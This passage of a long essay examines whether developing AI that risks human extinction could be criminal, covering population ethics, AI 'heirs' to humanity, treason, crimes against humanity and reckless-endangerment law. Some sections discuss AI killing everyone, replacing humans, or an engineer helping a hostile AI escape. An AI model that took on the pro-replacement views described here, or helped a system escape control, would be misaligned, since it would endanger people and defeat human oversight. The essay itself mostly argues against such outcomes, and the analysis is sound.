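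The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has a ceiling, so that after enough happy lives, further ones add almost nothing. But then the value of saving humanity could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live in a remote galaxy, because their lives may already have brought the total close to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of dependence a serious drawback.

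Doubting the total view doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that the total view is right, and weighs moral theories by multiplying what is at stake under each by its probability. One per cent of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is still 12,500 times the present population, so the total view would determine most of her decisions even though she thinks it is almost certainly wrong.

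All of this is a good reason not to prosecute the technician over a one-in-a-billion risk, but it gives little reason to excuse a developer who accepts a 10% risk. Häggström sees much to like in longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the very long future, but he now considers it an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill us and everyone we love by 2030.

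### What do the living lose?

On the person-affecting view, people who are never born have no complaint, because there is nobody for whom never existing is worse. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, which are complaints that actual people could make. Mara's case is different because, despite the non-identity problem, there will be a real woman whose life goes badly.

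Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing inherent in contractualism rules out a claim to be brought into existence. Finneron-Burns assumes that never existing cannot harm merely possible people, but a contractualist doesn't have to agree. If Mara's birth was good for her, perhaps never being born would have been a loss to her. But then she would never have existed to suffer that loss. It would also be odd if a couple who stopped at two children were denying the claims of many possible people, though the couple's own wishes might usually outweigh those claims.

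Even if the unborn have no claims, a painless extinction could still be wrong. Suppose an AI killed everyone in the same second, so that nobody felt anything and no one was left to grieve. The 20-year-old in Lagos would still lose perhaps 50 years of life. Epicurus thought that death cannot harm us, because when it comes we are no longer there. But this implies that painlessly killing a hermit whom nobody will miss would not harm the hermit, which is hard to believe.

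A developer might reply that the victim lost only a month, because a rival's AI would have killed her soon afterwards. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) discusses a general form of this argument. If humanity had not died out on a given day, whatever killed it would probably have done so slightly later, so no extinction ever seems to be much of a loss. Mogensen compares this to a young person who steps off the kerb and dies under a bus. Perhaps, had she survived that day, her injuries would have killed her a few weeks later. We still measure her loss against the life she could have had without the accident, rather than counting only those few weeks.

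Humanity could also die out without anyone being killed. McKinnon imagines that the real Voluntary Human Extinction Movement persuades most people to stop having children. Humanity would be close to extinction within a century, but she doubts that the childless would have violated anyone's rights. On the total view, their choice would be almost exactly as bad as a massacre, because nearly all of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives would be lost either way. Most of us think the massacre would be far worse, which suggests that the total view leaves out something important about killing.

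The last generation would still have reasons for regret. They would grow old without younger people to nurse them, and they might find it hard to see the point of what they were doing. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after our own deaths. He asks what we would do if we knew that we would live out a normal life but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after our death. In another version, everyone has become infertile.

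Scheffler conjectures that many of our activities would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher today may not live to see a cure, but she can hope that her successors will find one. According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, he thinks the loss would extend to political activism, building institutions and possibly even music, philosophy, food and sex. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that whatever we value for its own sake, including comfort and pleasure, could keep its value. His objection seems right for pleasures such as a good dinner, but much less so for a 40-year research programme.

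If Scheffler is even partly right, living people have an interest in having successors, and a prosecutor could cite that interest without giving the unborn any rights. But his argument fits a slow extinction better than a sudden one. If everyone died in the same second, nobody would have to live knowing that their work had no future. The argument might still apply to people who died earlier. A man who spent his life building up a library and died last year was counting on later readers, and wiping them out would arguably wrong him too.

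### Does humanity have value of its own?

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) claims that humanity has final value, which means value for its own sake rather than for what it produces, and that the right response to this value is to try to sustain humanity into the future. A forester might similarly think that the last grove of some ancient tree deserves protection even if nobody will ever visit it.

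This differs from trying to maximise the number of happy people. Someone who values tigers wants the species to survive and flourish, but needn't want as many tigers as the Earth can hold. On Frick's account, we could have a strong reason to prevent extinction but no reason to fill the galaxy with people. His account also explains Parfit's judgement about the two wars without calculations about 10<sup>16</sup> lives, since only the second war destroys humanity.

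It's less clear that humanity's value in itself would give a prosecutor another victim. McKinnon doubts it would be easy to show that humanity's endless continuation would be good in itself, and suggests that the best argument may appeal to aesthetic value. She thinks the ideals behind international criminal law are unlikely to extend to that kind of value. States punish people for vandalising monuments or shooting rare animals, so an offence doesn't need a human victim. But if someone burned down a crowded museum, the main charge would be for killing the people inside, not for destroying the paintings.

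### Could extinction be an improvement?

Most people think there is a strong reason not to conceive a child whose life would be unbroken agony. Far fewer think a couple do wrong by not having a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. A person-affecting theorist can explain it by pointing out that the miserable child, once born, has something to complain about, while the happy child who is never born does not exist to complain.

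Applied to the whole future, the asymmetry seems to have the alarming implication that we should let humanity die out. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would be worse than no life at all. That would be 10<sup>13</sup> miserable people, over a thousand times the present population. On this view, the happy lives give us no reason to keep humanity going, while the miserable ones give us a reason not to.

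Mogensen denies that the asymmetry supports this conclusion. Saying that adding happy people is neutral could mean that a world with the extra people is exactly as good as one without them. It could also mean that we can't rank the two worlds, just as we may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law. On the second reading, we may also be unable to rank a future with many happy people and some miserable ones against an empty world. The case for extinction then fails, but future people's well-being doesn't give us a case for survival either. The philosopher John Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can stop real harms from making an outcome worse.

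The philosopher David Benatar accepts the pessimistic conclusion that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A life full of joy with a single toothache would therefore be worse than never existing. Mogensen cites Todd May, who thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because humans torment so many animals.

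Parfit was not certain that the future would be good. Late in life he asked whether the happiness in human history would outweigh the suffering, and he said only that our descendants might make the future very good. This uncertainty matters a great deal on the total view, because if the average future life would be slightly worse than nothing, 10<sup>16</sup> of them would be a reason to welcome extinction.

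None of this gives a developer much of a defence. Benatar distinguishes between lives not worth starting and lives not worth continuing, and he doesn't recommend killing anyone. A killer can't excuse himself by arguing that his victim's grandchildren would have been unhappy or that his victim ate meat.

### Could AI be humanity's heir?

Some people expect AI to replace humanity and don't regret it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in 1988, and Musk's remark about a biological bootloader suggests a similar picture. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and turn out differently. If AI systems were conscious, wiser than us and happier, a defender of replacement could say that insisting on human descendants is just prejudice in favour of our own species.

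The argument has some merit. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but with billions of minds running on computers. These minds originally came from scans of human beings, and they still think and feel much as we do. Many of us would not see this as the kind of extinction we fear. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* (2024) that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways. Membership of a biological species may not be what matters most.

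Which successors would be acceptable depends on why we want humanity to survive. Someone who wants to conserve what already exists will want successors whose minds and bodies resemble ours, but someone who cares mainly that good values govern the future could accept much stranger descendants, provided they become alien "for the right reasons", as Mogensen puts it. He has little confidence in the values of a successor species that gained control at our expense.

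The AI systems that worry people would be a poor match for either standard. Their makers can't yet reliably choose such a system's goals, so they have no reason to assume it will be a worthy heir. Nobody knows whether an AI system could have good or bad experiences either, and many philosophers think a being has moral status only if it can. If AI systems can't, humanity might have no heir, even if they were active across the galaxy.

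On the total view, even this doubt may not be enough to rule out replacement. Software is easy to copy, so suppose there could be 10<sup>18</sup> digital minds, a hundred times Bostrom's conservative number of humans. If each would be as happy as a human, replacing us would increase expected well-being as long as there was more than a 1% chance that they were conscious. Someone who condemns AI developers for preventing 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives could therefore end up approving of human extinction. Digital minds could also suffer terribly, in which case their numbers would count just as heavily against replacing us.

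Defenders of AI successors can also point out that people might abuse digital minds. We treat animals very badly, and we might regard conscious software as just another tool. That is a good reason to be careful about creating such minds and to protect them if they exist, but it doesn't give them, or the companies that build them, a right to kill us.

The strongest reply is that replacing humanity could wrong the people alive at the time, even if their successors were better. A son who is cleverer and kinder than his father, and would make better use of the house, still may not kill him to get it, and many legal systems stop a murderer from inheriting from his victim. Objecting to the killing isn't prejudice against the son. The case would be different if people freely chose over several centuries to become digital, and the last biological human died at 95 among digital friends. Nobody would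 then have an obvious complaint, though Frick might still ask whether humanity had survived. A company that releases a system against most people's wishes doesn't give them that choice.

### Which accusations depend on the unborn?

A prosecutor who never mentioned the unborn could still accuse the developers of risking the greatest mass killing in history. That charge would stand under almost all the views above, even if the deaths were painless or happy machines followed. The exceptions are views on which only totals matter. A strict total utilitarian could think that enough happy machines made up for the killing, and someone who cared only about reducing suffering could welcome a painless end. Most people would see these implications as reasons to doubt the theories.

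Other accusations need more controversial premises. A prosecutor would have to give weight to future lives or to humanity itself to claim that killing the last 80 million people in Parfit's second war would be much worse than killing the first 7.9 billion. Scheffler's argument could add something, but probably not enough to support that claim. She would have to count each possible life as heavily as an actual one, and multiply the number of lives by the probability of losing them, to treat a one-in-a-million risk of extinction as equivalent to 10 billion deaths. She could hardly object to a world that freely chose to have no more children unless she thought that the unborn, or humanity, had some claim on it.

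A criminal law against risking extinction does not need any of these three accusations. McKinnon's proposed offence uses none of them, because it is based on what near extinction would do to the people who lived through it.

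## Is building dangerous AI like treason or a crime against humanity?

Some critics compare AI developers with the worst criminals in history. Elmore likens them to the defendants at Nuremberg, and the computer scientist Hugo de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, predicted a war over whether to build machines that might replace us. Such a comparison succeeds as a legal claim only if developers have done everything the crime's definition requires, but it can succeed as a moral analogy if their work resembles the crime in whatever makes the crime so terrible.

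### Treason needs an enemy

Under the US Constitution, treason consists only in levying war against the United States or in "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". A court can convict only if two witnesses testify to the same overt act or the accused confesses in open court. Under the treason statute, the accused must also owe allegiance to the United States.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cramer v. United States* (1945) shows how demanding U.S. treason law is. Anthony Cramer had become an American citizen in 1936. In June 1942 his old friend Werner Thiel landed from a German submarine to sabotage American industry. The two men met in public places to drink and talk. Cramer suspected that Thiel had come by submarine, and he put most of Thiel's $3,600 in his own safe-deposit box, but he denied knowing about the sabotage. A jury convicted him of treason, but the Supreme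 Court reversed the conviction. Witnesses had seen the men talk long and earnestly, but no two of them could testify to what the men said, and their testimony did not show that Cramer had given Thiel any help or even paid for the drinks.

Helping the enemy isn't enough for treason either. Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the Court's opinion, accepted that a citizen who profiteers or goes on strike in a defence plant may help the enemy. But in a passage that Chan Robles' *Aid and Comfort to the Enemy* cites, he wrote that there is no treason without adherence to the enemy and an "intent to betray". In *Haupt v. United States* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the father of another saboteur. The trial judge had told the jury to acquit him if he had meant only to help his son as an individual, not to help him carry out his plans for Germany.

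A prosecutor who charged AI developers with treason would have little trouble meeting the two-witness rule, because developers announce their new models and have hundreds of colleagues. But she could not name an enemy they had helped. American law defines an enemy as a foreign power or group that is fighting the United States, and a superintelligence that nobody has built doesn't meet that definition. Levying war requires people to band together and use force against the government, which software companies don't do. A company could be guilty of treason if it supplied AI to a country at war with the United States in order to help it win, but the same would be true if it supplied other goods, such as boots.

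The prosecutor might answer that the law presumes people intend the natural consequences of their acts. Jackson accepted this in *Cramer*, but only for consequences that someone in the defendant's position would reasonably expect. A developer who puts the chance of extinction at 10% does not expect it to happen.

### Can anyone owe allegiance to humanity?

In 1776 the Continental Congress resolved that everyone who lived in a colony and was protected by its laws owed allegiance to those laws, and that visitors owed it while they stayed. People owe allegiance in this sense in return for protection, but humanity has no government to protect them or demand their loyalty. American developers do owe allegiance to the United States, but they can present their work as patriotic by arguing that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't.

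States also punished disloyalty during the American Revolution, when people disagreed about where loyalty lay. A colonist was a traitor under English law if he supported his colony and under colonial law if he supported the king. In 1781 New York made it a felony even to claim that the king had any authority over the state, punishable by death or three years' service on an American warship.

According to the National Constitution Center, the overt-act rule ensures that treason covers conduct and not mere expression. A law against treason to humanity would need the same safeguard, or it might punish Moravec just for calling future machines our mind children.

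### Traitors to the species

Treason could still be a good moral analogy. In a 2008 paper, de Garis predicted that "species dominance" would be the main issue in world politics later this century. He calls the people who want to build godlike machines Cosmists and their opponents Terrans. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he explains that to the Terrans, building such machines means accepting a risk that they will one day exterminate us as pests. He expects that if the Cosmists insist on building them, the Terrans will eventually try to exterminate the Cosmists first, and that billions of people will die in the war.

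Hugo de Garis is predicting this accusation rather than making it. He spent years leading projects to build artificial brains in Japan, then in Utah and China, so the Terrans' anger would fall on people like him.

Whether the accusation of treason is fair depends on what the builders want. A soldier who opens the gates to a besieging army betrays everyone inside. If he accidentally blows up the fort by smoking beside the gunpowder, he may kill just as many of his comrades, and the survivors will blame him, but not for treason. Most AI developers are more like the careless soldier. They say they want people to flourish, and the disaster they risk would ruin their own plans.

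Someone who wanted machines to replace us, and worked to bring that about against our will, would be more like the soldier who opens the gates to the enemy. So would an engineer who helped a hostile AI system escape because he sided with it. Elon Musk says that Larry Page, one of Google's founders, called him a "speciesist" during an argument at a party for favouring humans over digital life, but arguing for digital life is very different from helping it replace us against our will.

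It's also doubtful that species matters to this kind of betrayal. Suppose a Martian had lived in Lagos for 30 years and his neighbours trusted him with their house keys. If he secretly gambled with their lives, he would betray them as much as a human neighbour would. His duty to them comes from living among them and accepting their trust, not from shared ancestry.

Some developers have asked for that kind of trust. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another person's interests before his own, as a trustee does when he manages an orphan's inheritance. If the trustee bets the money on a horse, he breaks his trust even if he hoped to double it for her and bet his own savings too. Breach of trust fits the critics' complaint better than treason does, because it doesn't have to involve an enemy. But it applies only to companies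 that made such a promise, and a sentence in a charter probably doesn't give everyone a right to sue.

### When is a disaster an attack?

Soon after *Cramer*, Jackson became the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg. According to Luban's *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* (2004), he chose the term "crimes against humanity". The laws of war already protected foreign civilians but did not cover what the Nazis had done to Germany's own Jews. A generation earlier, the United States had opposed trying Turkish officials for the Armenian genocide, arguing that the "laws of humanity" had no specific content.

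Crimes against humanity are now defined in Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The article lists acts such as murder, extermination, enslavement and torture. Such an act is a crime against humanity when someone commits it as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population and knows about the attack. The attack must also follow from the policy of a state or an organisation.

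Parts of this definition are broader than they seem. Luban points out that the attackers needn't hate their victims. An army that massacres villagers for their land commits the crime, even if it would have left them alone had they lived elsewhere. The victims can belong to any population, so a prosecutor would not have to show that they shared a race or religion.

But releasing a dangerous product isn't an attack. Courts require that civilians be the attack's main target, rather than people who happen to get hurt. If a company ignores cracks in its dam to save money, and the dam bursts and drowns a valley, the company has killed many civilians through its own policy, but it hasn't attacked them. Similarly, AI companies have a policy of building and selling AI, not of killing people.

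People can use AI to commit crimes against humanity. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines an engineer at an intelligence agency who designs a social media algorithm to promote posts that incite violence against an ethnic minority. She knows this will make the persecution worse, and mobs then attack the minority. The engineer contributes to an attack that others carry out, while the developers of superintelligence would be trying to prevent the outcome critics fear.

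A company may also be the wrong kind of organisation to commit a crime against humanity. Luban thinks the 11 September 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center very likely fit the wording of the Rome Statute, but he would not call them crimes against humanity, because terrorists rarely have governmental power over their victims. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions has even less of that power, though a company whose systems ran the courts and the police might have a great deal.

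For now the charge also fails because nobody has died in the disaster that critics fear, and the statute does not make it a crime to expose people to a risk of murder. It does punish attempts, but a person who hopes to avoid killing anyone is not attempting murder.

### Would recklessness be enough?

Even if a superintelligence killed millions of people and judges somehow decided that this was an attack, they would still have to consider what the developers intended and knew. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the defendant must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Coco explains that recklessness is not enough by default, and that the International Criminal Court has required a high degree of certainty. When several people carry out a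 plan together, the plan must be "virtually certain" to lead to a crime.

By that standard, even someone who put the risk at one half, as Geoffrey Irving does, would not have the knowledge that Article 30 requires. Oddly, Yudkowsky would have it if he built a superintelligence with present methods, because he is convinced that it would kill everyone, but an optimist who built an identical machine would not. The rule makes sense for a court that tries people for organising massacres, but it is a poor way to decide who may risk everyone's lives.

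Other courts have accepted less. The tribunal that tried crimes from the wars in the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. It followed an International Committee of the Red Cross commentary that describes a reckless person as one who isn't certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows that it has misidentified civilians as fighters before. The weapon misidentifies a school as an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator.

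Cases like this are the closest international law comes to supporting the critics' charge, because the general knowingly ran the risk that a machine would kill innocent people. But he was using a weapon in a war, and an AI company in peacetime could be just as reckless without committing a war crime.

The Rome Statute also makes some superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes. A civilian boss can be guilty if he consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated his subordinates were committing crimes against humanity, or were about to. A chief executive who ignores his safety team is a little like that boss, but the rule requires a crime by a subordinate, and most scholars think an AI system can't commit one because it has no guilty mind. If a system killed people and none of the staff had a criminal purpose, there would be no subordinate's crime for which to hold the chief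 executive responsible.

Coco also discusses the legal scholar Christine Carpenter's proposal to convict people without proof of intent or recklessness if they use AI in attacks dangerous enough to count as "ultrahazardous". The proposal would still require an attack, and Coco accepts that it would depart significantly from the traditional principles of international criminal law.

### Why humanity is not a protected group

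Genocide means committing certain acts with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". The acts include killing members of the group, preventing births within it and taking its children away. Unlike a crime against humanity, genocide doesn't have to be part of an organised attack. Luban mentions Abba Kovner, a Holocaust survivor who plotted in 1945 to poison Hamburg's water supply and said he ultimately wanted to kill six million Germans. A person with that aim who spread a deadly disease could be guilty of genocide even if he acted alone.

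Humanity isn't a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, since it contains all of them. A prosecutor could instead argue that anyone who intends to kill all humans must intend to destroy a particular group, such as Icelanders. But the words "as such" in the definition of genocide usually mean that the killer targets people because they belong to the group, and someone trying to kill everyone would kill Icelanders only because they were human. His attempt might therefore not count as genocide, even though an attempt to destroy one nation could.

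The proposed crimes of omnicide and postericide are partly meant to fill this gap in the law. But filling it would make little difference to most AI developers, because they don't intend to destroy anyone. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", hoped that the focus on intent would let courts convict people before they had killed very many. That works against someone like Kovner, who has a murderous plan that prosecutors can prove, but not against people who create a danger while hoping it won't cause harm.

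### Arendt, May and Luban

The idea of a crime against humanity may cover more than the statutes, which contain what governments were willing to agree on. In her book about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of European Jews to the death camps, the political theorist Hannah Arendt called the Holocaust a crime against humanity "perpetrated upon the body of the Jewish people". She thought genocide attacks human diversity, without which the word "humanity" would mean nothing.

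Extinction would end human diversity, since no people, language or religion would survive it. But Arendt was writing about men who decided which peoples were allowed to exist. She thought the judges should have told Eichmann that nobody could be expected to want to share the earth with him, because he had carried out a policy of not sharing it with the Jews. A developer who hopes to live a long life among other people has no such policy, though a Cosmist who thought humans should make way for machines might.

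Luban objects that Arendt's argument explains the value of groups but neglects the value of individuals apart from their groups. He credits the political theorist Richard Vernon with the point that one human group exterminating another would be a crime against humanity even if all groups were as alike as anthills. Similarly, risking human extinction would be hardly any less wrong if everyone on Earth spoke one language and followed one religion. Critics of AI development therefore need a different account from Arendt's.

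Larry May argues in *Crimes Against Humanity: A Normative Account* (2005) that an international court may try an individual only if the crime harms humanity, which usually means that the harm is group-based. Either the perpetrators choose their victims for belonging to a group, or they act on behalf of a state or a similar body. He adds that a state can't insist that outsiders stay out if it is unable or unwilling to protect its people's basic security.

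An indifferent machine would not choose its victims for any reason, so extinction doesn't fit May's first kind of group-based harm. But May uses group-based harm to explain why a massacre in one country should concern people in others. If everyone is in danger, everyone already has a reason to be concerned, so it seems reasonable to drop the requirement. On May's view, a government that lets companies endanger the whole world could hardly complain that other countries were interfering in its internal affairs.

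In Luban's own account, "humanity" can mean humankind, all the people there are, or humanness, the quality of being human. He thinks crimes against humanity offend against both. They violate humanness because we are political animals, who can't live without organised groups even though such groups always threaten us. In a crime against humanity, the government that should protect people persecutes or murders them instead, which Luban calls "politics gone cancerous". These crimes also offend against humankind because any of us could be attacked for belonging to a group we can't leave.

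Luban's point about humankind fits extinction better than it fits most massacres, because extinction would reach even a farmer in Iceland, who has little reason to fear the next massacre. His point about humanness fits badly, because an AI company isn't a government that has turned on its own people. Luban also writes that attacking people for their group membership violates humanity "as much as attacking them because they breathe would". A superintelligence might kill everyone, but the people who built it would not have attacked anyone for either reason.

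A government could come closer to what Luban has in mind. Suppose its own scientists warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and the government ordered companies to build it anyway to gain a military advantage. It would be putting its citizens in mortal danger with powers that exist to protect them, though it still would not be trying to kill them.

Luban also discusses grave environmental destruction, which is a much better comparison for reckless AI development than genocide is. He says such destruction may not violate anyone's humanness, but all of us have an interest in suppressing it, and that interest may well justify making it an international crime. Critics could say the same about risking extinction. They could then base their case for a new international offence on the danger to everyone, without having to argue that the developers resemble Eichmann.

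### Enemies of all humanity

Lawyers once called pirates enemies of all humanity. Luban (2018), in *The Enemy of All Humanity*, traces how the phrase came to describe people who commit crimes against humanity. It is probably the closest legal equivalent to a traitor to humankind. As with allegiance, it is hard to say what community such a person has offended. *Crimes Against Humanity and Hostes Generis Humani* (2018) acknowledges that both this community and the "we" who speak for it are problematic.

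The phrase "crime against humanity" is also dangerous. In his earlier article, Luban argues that someone who commits such a crime becomes, in principle, everyone's legitimate target. But he finds vigilante justice monstrous, because vigilantes can't be trusted to find out who is guilty or to choose a fitting punishment. He would leave punishment to courts that hold fair trials. A person who applied the label to AI engineers and forgot about the courts would end up killing people in the name of saving the species, as de Garis's Terrans do.

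The size of a harm doesn't show what kind of wrong someone has done, though critics are right that dangerous AI could do more harm than any crime in history. A pilot who drinks before a flight and crashes with 300 passengers aboard kills more people than almost any murderer. His recklessness is worse because so many lives depended on him, and he deserves a much heavier sentence than a drunk cyclist. But he didn't attack his passengers, and he risked his own life too.

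Extinction also differs from earlier atrocities in that everyone would be a victim. Arendt thought that a Jewish court could rightly judge Eichmann's crimes against the Jews, but that his crime against humanity needed an international tribunal. If AI endangers everyone, every judge is a potential victim, as are the developers' families, so no court would be a neutral outsider. But any state could treat the risk as a threat to its own people, without claiming to speak for humanity.

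## Does existing criminal law already forbid it?

A state that treats AI as a threat to its own people may not need a new crime, because many states already punish people for endangering others, even if nobody is hurt. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, it is an offence to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Typical examples are firing a rifle into the air at a wedding and racing through a town during a police chase.

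Suppose Nolan runs an AI company. He tells an interviewer that there is a 10% chance AI will kill everyone, then approves the next training run. Has he committed this offence?

### Reckless endangerment, element by element

A prosecutor would first need a state with a general offence of reckless endangerment, such as New York or Washington, and some link between that state and Nolan's work. The Code is only a template, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has only narrower offences, such as endangering a child.

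Conduct is the easy element to prove. Talking about a risk isn't a crime, so the charge must name something Nolan did. He approved the training run, and there will be emails that show it.

Danger is harder to prove. The words "may place" help the prosecutor, since she needn't find a particular person who nearly died. But Nolan's 10% probably covers everything that all the companies will build over the next decade or two. If we spread it evenly over the next 30 big models, each carries a risk of about 0.35%. That still means 28 million expected deaths, but Nolan never estimated the risk from this model alone. His lawyer will add that people have used the model for a year and humanity has survived. This is weak evidence that the run was safe, but jurors would find it hard to ignore.

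The AI researcher David Krueger told a press conference that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. If the gun were real, the case would be simple, because the Code presumes both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, even if he thought it wasn't loaded. The Code has no such presumption for software, so the prosecutor would have to prove the danger through expert witnesses, and experts disagree about it.

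Nolan's interview is strong evidence that he was aware of the danger. But the prosecutor must show he knew that his own work was dangerous, and Nolan could testify that somebody will build superintelligence whatever he does, and that the risk is 10% if his careful company leads and 15% if it doesn't. If he sincerely believes that, he thinks he is making people safer, and it is hard to say that he consciously disregarded a danger he was creating. The prosecutor's best answer would be a document showing that he overruled his own safety team to launch before a rival.

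The risk must also be substantial. The Code gives no figure, because what counts as substantial depends partly on the reason for taking the risk. A surgeon may take a 10% risk of killing a patient to remove a tumour, but nobody may take a 1% risk of killing a stranger for fun. A 10% chance of killing even one bystander would surely be enough. But the prosecution would have to prove that the risk was real, not just that Nolan believed in it. The defence could call computer scientists who think the danger is negligible, and quote Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate it. A juror who thought the danger was probably real but might well be imaginary would have to acquit.

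The prosecutor could reply that risk is just the chance of harm given what people know, so the training run is dangerous if informed people can't rule out disaster. That view is philosophically respectable, but she might struggle to persuade a judge to instruct the jury that way.

She must also show that the risk was unjustifiable, and that disregarding it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in Nolan's situation. His lawyer would point out that the government knows what AI companies do and has not forbidden it, that his competitors do the same work, and that the work may lead to cures for diseases. None of this is a complete defence, since a whole industry can be reckless. But to convict him, the jurors would have to agree that work Congress has debated for years and left legal is a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct.

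To prove causation, the prosecutor has to show that Nolan put people in danger, but she needn't trace a death back to the training run. He will argue that people would have been in just as much danger without him, because five other companies would have built the same thing. Street racers could make a similar excuse, but American courts have convicted racers even when the rival's car killed someone. A court might well reject Nolan's excuse because accepting it would mean that six companies could endanger the whole world without any of them being responsible.

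The prosecution would therefore most likely fail because it could not prove the danger or could not prove that the risk was unjustified. Even if it succeeded, the sentence would be at most a year in jail, because the Code makes reckless endangerment a misdemeanour.

### Nuisance, negligence and manslaughter

California has a crime of public nuisance, which covers anything injurious to health that interferes with a whole community's comfortable enjoyment of life. English courts held in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries that keeping large amounts of gunpowder or inflammable liquid near houses could be a public nuisance, even if nothing had exploded. Those judges had an easier decision than Nolan's jury because everybody knew what gunpowder did.

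England and Wales now have a statutory version that suits the critics better than anything in the Model Penal Code. Under section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, a person commits an offence by doing something that creates a risk of serious harm to the public, including death, if he intends that result or is reckless about it. In English law, a person is reckless if he knows of a risk and it is unreasonable for him to take it, so the prosecutor needn't prove a gross deviation from normal standards. The maximum sentence is ten years. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its managers work where this law applies.

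AI developers probably have little to fear from England's public nuisance offence at the moment. The prosecutor would have to prove that the risk exists, and a defendant can escape conviction by showing that he had a reasonable excuse. The best-known defendants have been protesters. In 2024 a judge jailed the climate campaigner Roger Hallam for five years for conspiring to cause a public nuisance on London's orbital motorway, and appeal judges later cut the sentence to four. Still, a jury that accepted a 10% chance of extinction would find it easier to convict an AI developer in London than in New York.

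Criminal negligence could cover a developer who sincerely thinks AI is harmless but ought to know better. It rarely leads to a conviction unless someone gets hurt. Florida makes it an offence merely to expose another person to injury through "culpable negligence", but its courts interpret those words as something close to recklessness, and the maximum sentence is 60 days.

Companies can commit manslaughter too. Under a 2007 British statute, a company is guilty if the way it organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches a duty of care, and if its senior managers played a substantial part in the breach. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and nobody goes to prison. Because the offence requires a death, it could matter only after a disaster smaller than extinction, such as an AI system cutting off a hospital's electricity and killing a dozen patients.

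### Is unpredictability an excuse?

In *Artificial Guilt?*, a 2026 Just Security guide for practitioners, the lawyers Geltzer and Habenicht describe a more general obstacle. Most crimes require the defendant to have acted knowingly or willfully, but a generative AI model can answer the same question differently each time and may have abilities that surprise its developers. A developer who couldn't predict what his model would do can argue that he didn't knowingly cause the harm.

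Prosecutors could avoid this problem by charging recklessness, though juries have not always accepted that charge. After three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto, prosecutors in Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide. They argued that executives knew about the design flaw and ignored it to save money. The jury acquitted the company, although the danger was far better understood than the dangers of superintelligence are.

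The guide contrasts this with the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two huge dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building in California. Knoller had received repeated warnings, and the dogs had got out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. She admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them, but she kept walking them without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. California's Supreme Court later held in her case that this kind of murder requires only that the defendant know she is endangering someone's life, not that death be highly probable.

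Knoller's behaviour closely resembles what critics accuse AI developers of doing. She knew she couldn't control dogs stronger than herself, but took them out among her neighbours anyway. Her case differs in that the dogs had already bitten people and had killed a woman by the time she was prosecuted. Geltzer and Habenicht think a developer would probably face a serious risk of conviction only after ignoring credible and specific warnings of grave harm, not just general worries about AI, and refusing safeguards that others in the field recognise.

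Their argument works well for harms that nobody saw coming, but less well for extinction. Developers who warn about loss of control say that a superintelligence would be dangerous because they can't predict what it would do. A zookeeper who let a tiger out in a shopping street couldn't defend himself by saying he had no idea whom it would bite. Unpredictability makes it hard to prove that a defendant foresaw a particular injury, but it can help to prove that he knew he was putting people in danger. In an AI case, however, the prosecutor would also have to convince the court that the system was dangerous, which is obvious with a tiger.

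### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University. According to Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026), Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, had asked ChatGPT before the attack about ammunition, his gun's power at close range and when the student union would be busiest. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* adds that he asked how many victims it usually takes to get media attention.

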